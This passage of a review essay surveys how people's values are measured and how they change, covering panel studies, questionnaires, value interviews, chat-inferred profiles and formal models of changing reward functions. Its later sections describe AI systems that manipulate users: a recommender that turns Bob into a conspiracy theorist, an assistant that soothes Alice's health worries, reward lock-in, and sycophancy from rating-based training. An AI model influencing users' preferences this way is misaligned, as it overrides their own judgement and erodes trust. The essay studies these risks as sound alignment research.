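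Both explanations predict the same choices in every session. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, tiredness would change her planner but not her rewards, whereas settling on a new view would change her rewards. More pairs of patients would give a better estimate of her weights in each session without showing which explanation is right. Her values and her effort may also both have stayed the same. If practice made her answers less erratic, the fitted model would give less weight to features she had never cared about, and her rule would appear to become simpler.

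People who used many features throughout are just as hard to interpret. They may not have formed a view yet, in which case the system should wait and ask them more questions. Or they may believe that a decision this serious requires weighing everything each time.

Participants' accounts are only weak evidence. Those who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings differed most from the fitted weights among people with stable answers, who said that many features mattered but seemed to use only a few. Tired people might do this, but so might people who think a good decision should consider every feature. The difference between groups was also only borderline significant, and it didn't appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in their own words.

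### Values over years

Five sessions took a little over eight days on average, which is a short time for a person's values to change. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed Schwartz's values for much longer, using seven surveys of 1,599 Dutch people between 2008 and 2020. They measured rank-order stability, the correlation between people's positions relative to one another in two surveys. For security, it is 1 if the order of people from those who care most about it to those who care least stays the same, even if everyone has come to care about it more.

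The average correlation was only about 0.54 between surveys a year apart, which might suggest that people's values change quickly. But it was still 0.44 after 12 years. If all of the first year's reshuffling had been lasting change and had continued at the same rate, almost no correlation would have remained by then. A simple formula separates the two influences:

observed correlation = reliability × (yearly stability)^years

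Reliability shows how far noise weakens the correlation, and this effect is the same however far apart the surveys are. Yearly stability shows how closely people's underlying positions in one year match those in the next, so its effect builds up over time. A reliability of 0.55 and a yearly stability of 0.982 fit the Dutch figures closely:

| Time between surveys | Observed correlation | If all differences were lasting change | With noise and slow change |
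|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 years | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 3 years | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 12 years | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

On these figures, the correlation between people's underlying values in 2008 and 2020 would be about 0.8. Most of the difference between one year's answers and the next year's would be noise, including moods that passed before the next survey. The estimate is rough because it assumes that values change at a steady rate and that errors in different surveys are unrelated. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that small departures from the assumed process of change can badly bias such estimates.

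Sociologists have applied similar reasoning to attitudes and habits. If changes last, a person's answers should be more alike in neighbouring surveys than in distant ones, whereas if she only departs temporarily from a settled view, the time between surveys should make no difference. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) compared these two accounts on 183 questions from an American survey that interviewed people three times, about two years apart. Most questions appeared in three separate panels, which gave 536 sets of answers. Settled views fitted better in 71% of them and lasting change in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Lasting change fitted better in all three panels for only three questions, about reading newspapers, going to bars and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, because someone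 who buys a gun usually still has it two years later.

Vaisey and Kiley conclude that when someone changes an answer, an observer should assume the change won't last. This is a reasonable starting point for Ruth's app, but their method can't show how many people changed for good, and it could miss a few who did. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) contrasts findings of stability, which come from short studies, with growing evidence from longer studies that people change after major life transitions.

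A change in average scores is evidence of real change because random errors tend to cancel out across many people. In the Dutch data, the youngest generation, born between 1980 and 1992, came to care more about security, self-direction, universalism and benevolence, and less about stimulation and power. Older generations changed less, and the oldest hardly at all. Hedonism, achievement and conformity stayed the same on average in every generation. The youngest group had only 106 people, but Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, also found change in early adulthood. In their two studies, which followed Germans for 18 and 26 years, values kept changing until about the age of 40. We can infer little about one person from an average, though, since some people may have changed in the opposite direction.

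Values that change by a few per cent a year can't explain why people changed up to a fifth of their answers within days. But people could change their minds about who should get a kidney without changing their values, and most participants had probably never thought about the question before. Someone who cares about both fairness and saving lives could decide by the third session that fairness means helping whoever has waited longest, and still hold both values as before.

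### Life events

A major life event gives an observer more reason to believe that a change in someone's values is real. *The structure of intraindividual value change* reports four studies that followed people over time, in which people who had been through more life-changing events also changed their values more. When one value became more important to people, compatible values tended to rise slightly and conflicting ones to fall. If Ruth really has come to care more about nature, she may also care a little more about other people's welfare and a little less about status, a pattern that unrelated errors in her answers would not produce.

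A temporary reaction can look like a lasting change of values. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* describes research on young Israelis during the 2006 war with Lebanon, when security, tradition and power became more important to them while self-direction, stimulation and hedonism became less so. The same review cites a study of Finnish adolescents, for whom security became more important after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but soon returned to its earlier level. A survey taken just after the attacks would have made that increase look lasting.

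Some people may also be more likely to change their values than others. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, studied 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples. Those who gave similar importance to conflicting values, or very different importance to compatible ones, changed more afterwards. Daniel and colleagues suggest that young people change to resolve such conflicts. Careless answers could contribute to the result, because a child who rushed through the first survey and answered the next one properly would seem to have had incoherent values and then changed them.

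### Designs that separate the explanations

Response stability ignores the order of a person's answers, so it can't distinguish a change of mind from noise. Suppose three people each see the same pair of patients, A and B, twice in each of five sessions:

| Person | Answers in sessions 1 to 5 | Response stability | Sessions with conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes her mind | AA, AA, AA, BB, BB | 60% | 0 |
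| Chooses erratically | AB, AA, BA, BB, AA | 60% | 2 |
| Depends on her mood that day | AA, BB, AA, BB, AA | 60% | 0 |

Repeated questions within a session identify the erratic person, because her values are unlikely to change in 22 minutes. Keswani and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could calculate how often answers change within a session, separately from changes between sessions. The order of the sessions then helps to distinguish a change of mind from a mood, but it isn't conclusive. If someone chose A in three sessions and B in two, a random order would produce a single switch one time in five.

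Delayed repeats, for example after a month's rest, would make the order more informative and also test for fatigue. People who had simplified their rules because they were tired should go back to considering more features, at least at the start of the new session, while people who had settled on a view should keep the simpler rule. Researchers could also compare the beginnings and ends of sessions, or randomly assign some people to sessions of 15 pairs instead of 60. Boerstler and colleagues recommend manipulating the possible causes of instability in this way, since their own data are only correlational. During a long delay, though, people may have new experiences that change their views.

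Asking people why they made a choice could distinguish between explanations that predict the same choices. A participant who now looks only at years of life might say that a kidney does the most good where it adds the most time, or she might admit that she stopped reading the other rows. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) used a limited version of this approach, discussing kidney allocation with participants and asking them to decide between three pairs of patients. Asking about each decision as it happens would also make people less likely to forget their reasons. But people don't always know their reasons, and having to give them may change what they choose.

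Keswani and colleagues also suggest showing people their own inconsistencies. A researcher could present someone with two opposite answers they gave to the same pair and ask which one they stand by. Someone who had made a slip would reject one of them, and someone who had changed their mind could explain what was wrong with their earlier answer. The researcher should hide which answer came first, because people may defend their latest choice just to seem consistent. Neither kidney experiment tested this. Boerstler and colleagues' confirmation window asked people only about the choice they had just made, without reminding them that they had previously chosen the other patient.

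A person might also say that both answers are fine because the two patients have equally strong claims. Her choices would then vary even though her view was stable, and a system that treated her latest choice as her considered judgement would infer a preference she doesn't have. Researchers could check for this by adding a "no preference" option to every pair.

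## Asking people about their values, and how asking changes the answers

Suppose Ruth's app asks why she orders less meat, and she writes, "I went off it after reading about pig farming, except at my mum's, and I wish I hadn't had that burger on Friday." Her answer includes a reason, an exception for her mother's cooking and regret about the burger, none of which appear in her order history. Knowing the reason lets the app stop considering blood tests and higher prices as explanations.

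People's explanations of their values can also be unreliable. Ruth may not know why she stopped eating meat, or she may give the reason that makes her look best. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because writing a sentence is also behaviour, and an observer has to assume that people mostly mean what they write. But this assumption is easier to accept than a complete theory of someone's biases, and researchers have built several procedures on it.

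### Questionnaires

The most common procedure is to have people rate general statements. Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of his 19 values. One of them describes someone to whom it is important to care for nature. Respondents rate how much each portrait resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The researcher then calculates

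priority of a value = average of its 3 ratings − average of all 57 ratings

The subtraction corrects for people who rate everything highly. If Ruth gives the nature portraits an average of 5 and all the portraits an average of 4.5, nature scores 0.5. If a friend gives them 4 and averages 3 overall, nature scores 1, so it counts as a higher priority for the friend than for Ruth, although the friend rated it lower. The subtraction also makes each value's score depend on the ratings for all the others. If Ruth raises her three ratings for achievement from 3 to 5, her overall average goes up by 0.11, and the score for each of her other 18 values drops by 0.11 although she rated them the same as before.

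People also read the questions and use the scale differently. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) interviewed 20 people who had completed the questionnaire. One had struggled to say whether she wanted her country to be secure and stable, because agreeing might make her sound like a Republican. Another suspected that she tended to choose the middle of the scale because she was Korean. A third realised that she had misread the questions about leadership.

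The questionnaire doesn't record context, since the portraits describe people in general. Ruth has to give one answer about pleasure that covers both noon and midnight.

A values questionnaire can record change if people take it more than once, but they may remember their earlier answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* avoids this problem by splitting the questionnaire into three versions with one portrait per value. When 100 people completed all three, average scores for some groups of values differed between versions by as much as 0.37 points. Researchers can cancel out such differences across a group by varying the order of the versions, but they can't do this for one person. If Ruth's score rises by 0.3 from one version to the next, the different portraits could account for the whole increase.

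### Written reasons for choices

A person's reasons are easier to interpret alongside the choice they explain. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses a 2020 survey in which 1,376 people advised a Dutch municipality on energy policy. Each person divided 100 points among six options and could explain each choice in writing. Four annotators labelled the values in the 3,229 explanations, which came from 876 people. The analysis covers the five most common values.

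The method ranks a person's values from choices alone by giving each value the points of every option it is relevant to. A value counts as relevant to an option if at least 20 explanations in the whole survey connected the two.

Suppose a resident gives 10 points to having the municipality take the lead, 20 to letting residents organise things themselves, 30 to leaving it to the market, 20 to large-scale generation in a few places, none to energy storage and 20 to becoming a major supplier. She says she supports the market because companies should take charge, a reason the annotators label as leadership. She supports large-scale generation because it would spare the rest of the landscape.

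Her points alone put cost-effectiveness and cooperation above both of these values, yet she mentions neither. The method resolves the conflict in favour of her words. It assumes that cost-effectiveness and cooperation played no part in the two choices she explained, and takes away the points they had received from them:

| Value | Score from choices alone | Score after reading her reasons |
|---|---|---|
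| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 50 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

This relies on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that someone who values a thing treats it as a reason when deciding what to do, so it should appear in her explanation. But people often leave out what they take for granted. The resident may have ruled out anything unaffordable before comparing the options, and so seen no need to mention cost.

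To test the method, two evaluators read people's choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. The best version, which combined this step with two similar ones, matched the evaluators' shared judgements 2.64 times as often as the ranking from choices alone. Ranking values by how often people mentioned them did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from using people's explanations.

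The comparison makes the words look somewhat more useful than they are. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so the choices-only method ranked it first, or tied for first, for everyone. The evaluators also agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both made, and nobody asked the residents themselves.

Liscio and colleagues also designed a method for choosing whom to ask follow-up questions. It ranks each person's values once from their choices and once from their explanations, then adds 2 points for each pair of values that the two rankings put in opposite orders and 1 point for each pair tied in only one ranking. For five values, the total can range from 0 to 20. The resident in the example scores 12, against an average of 8, so the system would contact her early to ask whether it had interpreted her reasons correctly. If it had, she could reconsider her choices or add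 another reason.

In a simulation that used the annotators' labels as people's replies, this strategy did no better than choosing people at random. It tended to select people who had written very little, because a short explanation leaves most values tied, which produces a large score. An app that used this strategy might keep questioning the people who least wanted to write. The simulation didn't test whether a conversation would resolve real conflicts, since nobody took part in one.

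The method records context by noting which values matter for which option, though the final ranking adds the options together. It is badly suited to recording change because correcting a conflict can only remove a connection between a value and an option. If a removed connection became important to the resident in a later consultation, the method would not restore it.

### Interviews and the moral graph

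In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot to interview people about what they pay attention to when they choose. They define values as the criteria in a choice that are more than a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might want it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects a value.

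The procedure has five steps:

1. The participant picks one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. They come from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, and someone who wants to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The participant says what the chatbot should consider when it replies.
2. GPT-4, the language model behind the interviewer, asks what the participant pays attention to in similar choices. If the answer is a slogan or a rule, it asks what good the rule protects. It can also ask for a story from the participant's own life or about someone they admire.
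3. GPT-4 checks that the criteria are more than means to an end and writes them on a "values card", which the participant can edit.
4. Participants read stories, also by GPT-4, about fictional people who replace one value with another in a particular context. They say whether each person became wiser.
5. If a majority say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context. The values and arrows together form the moral graph.

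The researchers then rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages. A value scores well if people consider it wiser than other values that score well. If some participants consider A wiser than B, and others consider D wiser than A, the votes for A also raise D's score.

The trial involved 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took each person 15 minutes. Almost all of them (97%) arrived at a card, including some who had started with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. When the researchers showed people their own value next to one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, 89% agreed that their value's position was fair.

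Klingefjord and colleagues also looked at whether their method gave weight to relevant experience. Among participants who had had an abortion or considered one, the most common value was "informed autonomy". Its PageRank position rose as more people voted, while its position by direct votes fell slightly. This suggests that the method can bring out knowledge that a simple vote would miss, although the evidence comes from one value on one topic.

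High satisfaction is weak evidence that the graph is accurate, because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. Participants might have agreed just as readily with a well-written story in which the same person's values changed in the opposite direction. Showing reversed stories to a second group would test this. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. The researchers also asked participants what a chatbot should consider when advising a stranger, which may differ from the values participants live by. Ruth could want a chatbot to respect people's freedom to eat what they like while holding herself to a stricter standard.

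The graph records context better than the other procedures because every arrow applies to a stated situation, such as advising someone in distress. But the arrows show what a majority thinks about a fictional person, not how real people changed. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest instead using real changes that people describe in conversation. Ruth could say that she used to look for the biggest portion and now looks for meals that no animal suffered for, and explain what she learned in between.

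### Values inferred from ordinary chat

Yun and colleagues mainly wanted to know how people would judge a language model's attempt to work out their values from ordinary conversation. Their 20 participants chatted with a chatbot called Day six to ten times each, over 24 days on average. Its instructions, which didn't mention values, were to behave like a curious friend. Each participant sent it an average of 159 messages, about taxes, dinner plans, their jobs and their families.

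A language model then read the chats a few messages at a time and extracted two topics from each group of messages. It sorted the topics into six life contexts (people, lifestyle, work, education, culture and leisure). Each topic had a score for how positively the person had spoken about it and a link to the messages it came from. Finally, the model predicted how each person would answer the 57-item questionnaire and explained its predictions.

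The model's ratings matched people's own exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two sets of random ratings would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. Random ratings are an easy baseline to beat, because people's real answers cluster and a model can come close by giving everyone a typical rating. For independence of thought, 75% of the model's ratings were within one point, but agreement beyond chance was only 0.01, where 1 would be perfect, so the ratings gave almost no information about how participants differed on that value. Agreement beyond chance was highest for humility, at 0.48, and achievement, at 0.41.

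In a blind comparison of two charts of their values, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the one based on their own answers and five preferred the model's. The participant who had misread the leadership questions was one of the five.

The model's explanations show where it went wrong. It treated a cheap kebab lunch as evidence that one man didn't care about wealth. It gave a woman the highest score for avoiding shame because she had written that she lived as if embarrassed to exist, but she had given herself a 3 and said she didn't much care what others thought. It also treated silence about a value as indifference to it. One man had rated national security 5, but the model rated it 2 because he had never brought it up.

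These mistakes come partly from the topics people happen to discuss with a chatbot. Yun and colleagues quote a participant who pointed out that if she keeps talking about her job, the model will base its impression of her on her job. More chat of the same kind wouldn't correct this, just as more trips on the same Shanghai roads wouldn't reveal whether a driver cared about fuel or time.

The procedure sorts topics by context, but the questionnaire merges the contexts into one score per value. Because chats have dates, they could in principle record change as it happens, along with the person's reasons for it, but this study combined all the chats into a single profile. Yun and colleagues warn that such a profile can make a temporary state look like a permanent trait, for example if someone chats mostly during exams. The participants were also mostly students and graduates in their twenties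 whom the researchers found through their own networks.

### Answers made up on the spot

All these procedures assume that people hold a view before anyone asks for it. Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research suggesting that people often assemble a preference from whatever comes to mind when they hear the question. Asking then helps create the preference the researcher is trying to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the same objection to the ratings that developers use to train language models.

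Some of the evidence comes from framing. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die, although the two statements mean the same thing. Someone with a settled view of the risk should give the same answer to both.

The order of questions matters too. If people simply looked up two fixed opinions, then

P(yes to A, then yes to B) = P(yes to B, then yes to A)

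Survey researchers have found that the order of questions systematically affects people's answers. For example, asking people about animal welfare first might change how much they then say they enjoy burgers. Some theorists describe this with the mathematics of quantum measurement, because in quantum theory each measurement alters the state that is measured next.

A third line of evidence comes from comparing people's choices with the prices they set. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people often chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. The choice implies that the safer bet has the higher utility and the price implies the opposite, so no single set of utilities fits both answers. This complicates any method that pools choices and ratings as evidence of one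 reward function.

Sometimes people may have no view at all. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when researchers asked the same people the same political questions months apart, the answers to some of the questions were close to random. People who lack an opinion often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined two sets of ratings of AI replies and found that inconsistent answers skewed in particular directions rather than cancelling out. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of raters would change some close verdicts, so not all of these changes come from removing people without real opinions. The less consistent raters may also have held different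 values from the rest, in which case removing them hides a disagreement.

The objection is strongest for unfamiliar or abstract questions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than another. People's general values also seem more settled than their answers to new questions. Leijen and colleagues followed Dutch adults for 12 years and found that they kept much of their order relative to one another. That would be hard to explain if they had invented their answers each time.

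### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Conversation can shift even answers to a general values questionnaire. *Deflecting the Value Compass* reports a preregistered experiment from September 2026 with 200 American adults. Each read three real requests for advice from people who had to weigh their own interests against those of others. One writer was considering a better job in another city, but her partner preferred to stay. Another had a sports scholarship, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third planned to move out while his family still needed his money and care. After each request, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in one of the three short versions of Schwartz's questionnaire.

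The groups differed only in the second round. Before writing their advice, 50 people each talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as thinking partners and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that set out the considerations in the request, and could not reply to it.

The researchers scored personal focus, which is the weight a person gives to openness to change and self-enhancement minus the weight given to conservation and concern for others. They measured the effect of talking as

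(change in a chat group from round 1 to round 2) − (change in the group that only read)

This came to 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. Almost all of it came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Participants rated concern for others about as highly as before, but its score fell, mainly because they rated everything else higher on average.

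The effect was gone by the end of the third round, which involved no AI and took about six minutes, with differences from the reading group ranging from −0.06 to 0.08. Roughly a third of the narrowing of the gap came from the reading group, whose personal focus rose gradually over all three rounds. The chat groups had not quite returned to their starting point, so a person's answers may also drift slightly with repeated questioning.

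Such a brief shift resembles what happens to Ruth between noon and midnight, and is not a value change. But it occurs just when someone is making a decision or answering questions about their values. Participants' ratings of the chatbot also did not predict how much they shifted, so their opinion of it gave them little chance of noticing the shift.

The experiment can't show what caused the shift. People who chatted spent about four minutes longer on the second round than those who read, so extra time to think may have contributed. The requests were also about strangers, and people might react differently to their own dilemmas. The results don't show what would happen to someone who talks to a chatbot every day.

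The moral graph interview is also a conversation with a language model and lasts about as long, so a values card written at the end may partly reflect what the conversation brought to mind. *Deflecting the Value Compass* recommends measuring values before a conversation or well after it, or using a separate method that doesn't involve the chatbot.

### Varying the questions

One reply to the objection is to ask the same thing in several ways. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating questions in later sessions, rewording them and changing their order. Answers that stay the same throughout probably reflect a view the person already holds.

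Answers that vary are harder to interpret. Suppose Ruth picks lentil curry over beef 90% of the time when the menu calls the curry kinder to animals, and 30% of the time when the menu calls it meat-free. Pooling equal numbers of choices from each menu gives 60%, which looks like a mild preference for lentils.

Ghafouri and colleagues would accept a mild preference if different legitimate considerations came to Ruth's mind on different days, but not if her answer changed only because the wording did. It is hard to tell which is happening here. The first label might flatter her, or it might remind her of something she cares about and tends to forget when hungry. An observer has to decide whether the reminder improves her judgement or distorts it, and can't tell from her answers.

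Consistent answers can also mislead. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people who had chosen between two options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when they had no firm preference beforehand. If the app asks Ruth about lentils in March and again in April, her first answer may influence her second. Researchers could check for this by asking some people only in April.

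People can also answer consistently while interpreting a question differently from how the researcher meant it. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will give steady answers when asked repeatedly, so their different interpretations will look like a difference in values. To detect this, the researcher has to ask them what they think the word means.

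### Letting people correct the result

Another response is to show people what the system has inferred and let them change it. Participants in the moral graph study edited their cards, and Yun and colleagues let people read the model's reasoning for all 57 ratings. This quickly exposes errors such as the cheap kebab, which the participant found laughable.

The correction step works less well when the explanation sounds convincing. The man whom the model had rated 2 on national security read that he never seemed to think about it, and decided that this was true. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have disowned a value he holds because the argument was fluent. The correction step can't show which happened, because he ends up agreeing with the model either way.

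Yun and colleagues recommend making people less likely to agree automatically with a system's inferences. The system could ask for the person's own answer before revealing its inference, show how uncertain it is, quote the messages it relied on, and give reasons for and against its conclusion. For the security question, it could have said that the topic had never come up and left the rating blank.

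An app should also record the date and context of each correction. Ruth might delete "enjoys burgers" from her profile the morning after a late night and feel differently by Friday.

### Helping people form a view

The last reply is to accept that people often work out what they think while answering, and to try to help them do it well. Blair, Larson and Law built a system for this in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). In their first study, 21 people decided whether a simulated agent was behaving respectfully as it gathered apples in orchards, some of which belonged to other agents.

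The system first shows a varied set of examples, and the person says whether each is respectful and why. A language model then suggests which features the person seems to be relying on, along with others they might have overlooked. The person explains why each one does or doesn't matter. If this changes their mind, they can go back and judge the examples again. Once their view has settled, the system asks about the new example it is least sure of, using

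uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

An example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.9, while one with 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.1, so the system asks about the first. A language model then judges further cases on the person's behalf, using the finished conversation as its instructions.

The system predicted people's judgements 9–12% more accurately than a version without the reflective dialogue, both in that study and in a second one, in which nine people considered dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each person went through the process only once, to keep sessions short.

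Participants judged the 50 test cases after the dialogue, so it may have brought out a view they already had or given them one. Either would explain the result, because a model that had read the dialogue would predict their judgements better in both cases. Having participants also judge some of the test cases before the dialogue would show how far their views had moved.

Blair and colleagues want people's answers to shift somewhat, because they assume that people form preferences in unfamiliar situations through reflection. But the language model chooses which overlooked features to mention, and *Deflecting the Value Compass* found that even a chatbot instructed to stay neutral moved people in a particular direction. The danger is greater if a system's training rewards it for changing its users.

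A researcher could look for such influence by having two differently designed systems, or a system and a human interviewer, help similar groups of people with the same question. If the groups reached different conclusions on average, the helper would have influenced their answers. The researcher could also return a month later and ask people to judge new cases unaided. A view that had faded by then would probably have come from the conversation. A view that lasted, and that people could defend against a good opposing argument, would be a better guide to what they value, even if they had not held it before being asked.

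## Which of a person's changing values to act on

An assistant that knew exactly what a person valued at every point in her life would still have to choose which of those values to serve when they conflicted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food.

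What the assistant should do depends partly on why she changed her mind. If she is only hungry, or her doctor has told her that she has recovered, her values may be the same as before. But if she has lived with the diet for a year and decided that enjoying her food matters more to her than living longer, her earlier values support refusing and her current ones support ordering.

The assistant may also have caused the change. Carroll and colleagues imagine that its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly content with her diet, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

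### Dynamic-reward decision processes

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- the possible states of the world, s
- the person's possible cognitive states, θ, which cover anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions
- the actions, a, that the AI system can take
- the probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) that an action leads to each new state of the world and of the person
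- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state

An ordinary decision process has one reward function. When a person's values change, there are several, and each can be used to evaluate every step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Alice's reward function in January can be used to evaluate what the assistant does for her in June, and vice versa. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

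A researcher could combine these into one large reward function that takes θ as an input. But someone would still have to decide whether January's values or June's determine the reward for a meal in June.

In the model, a system influences a person if her reward functions develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. Because θ includes moods and beliefs, a system can influence a person in this sense without changing her values.

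### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing at each step. Showing it makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. He rates the two actions as follows:

| Bob's outlook | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | +10 |
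| Conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his original outlook and the system maximises the sum of his ratings, each given at the time. The first exposure costs 100, and every later one earns 100:

| Number of steps | Total if the system always shows the content | Total if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From three steps onwards, the system does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects at the start.

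Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple environments in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. A system that plans far enough ahead will switch her to the second reward function if it can achieve a higher long-run average rating from her under the second than under the first.

Bob could rate the first exposure at −1,000 to reflect how bad he thinks the change is. But Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings to cancel this out, and neither version would have a reason to stop escalating.

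Serving Bob's initial values protects him if the system learns them before he has seen any conspiracy content. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, the policy that serves them best is to keep showing him that content. If he later drifts back to his original outlook, the system will convert him again, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his values from time to time may not help, because while he is locked in, he will ask for more conspiracy content.

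### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give such a system:

| Objective | Values used to judge each step | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at that step | The system converts Bob |
| Final reward | The values she ends up with | The system converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The values she starts with | The system can lock them in, or make her miserable in pursuit of them |
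| Natural shifts reward | The values she would have had at that step without the system | The system can't help her develop better values than these, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her values at that step, with a ban on any policy that alters how they develop | Often the system can only do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Her current values, for the next step only | The system is less capable and can still exploit quick forms of influence |
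| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which values are correct |
| ParetoUD | All the values she could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

An example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the trouble with initial values most clearly. A character called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he is doing nothing about it, and being a poet wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write. As a side effect, it changes his values: once he is a poet, he hates it and rates every step at −10. The system keeps encouraging him because it counts only his old ambition. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because without the system Derek would still have wanted to be a poet.

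Planning only one step ahead rules out slow forms of influence but still allows quick ones, such as clickbait, which gets attention now but loses the user's trust later. A system that planned further ahead would account for that loss of trust, which is one reason YouTube explored longer planning. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender can end up behaving as if it had planned the whole session if it repeatedly picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest session and its developers keep retraining it on the results.

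ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook, Taylor the teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. Pareto efficiency rules out a policy if another acceptable one would be better for one version of Taylor and no worse for the rest. In Bob's case, his original self objects to any exposure, so the system can only do nothing.

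Under simplifying assumptions, current methods resemble several of these objectives. A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over time comes close to optimising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished replies is closer to optimising final reward, which helps explain why such models flatter people. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it over long conversations would resemble optimising initial reward.

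Carroll and colleagues also argue that no formula based only on the ratings and how they change could work in every case. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she rates being nudged at +100 and being left alone at −100. These are the same numbers as Bob's, so any such formula must treat the two cases alike. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, although others would call the nudge paternalistic. If both common reactions are right, the difference between the cases depends on something other than the ratings.

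### Following present values

There is a good argument for giving Alice the meal she asks for now, since she will eat it and live with the consequences. She is a competent adult, and an assistant that overruled her because of what she said last year would reduce her control over her own life.

The argument is weaker if the assistant shaped what she now wants. It also doesn't justify adding up her ratings over time, because people in different states may use the scale differently. Suppose an app can make Ruth excitable by bombarding her with notifications. Applying a set of ratings from Carroll and colleagues to her case:

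| Ruth's mood | Notifications | No notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 5 |
| Excitable | 20 | 25 |

In either mood, she would rather not have the notifications. But over ten steps, her ratings at the time add up to 50 if the app leaves her alone and 185 if it bombards her until the last step. An app that maximised this total would therefore do something she opposes in both moods.

An assistant could follow Alice's current request without planning to influence her later ones. That removes its incentive to persuade her over long periods, but it would still gain immediately from flattering her.

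### Keeping to initial values

In her first request, Alice told the assistant how to treat her second one. If the assistant drops that instruction as soon as she asks, the instruction is useless as a commitment device.

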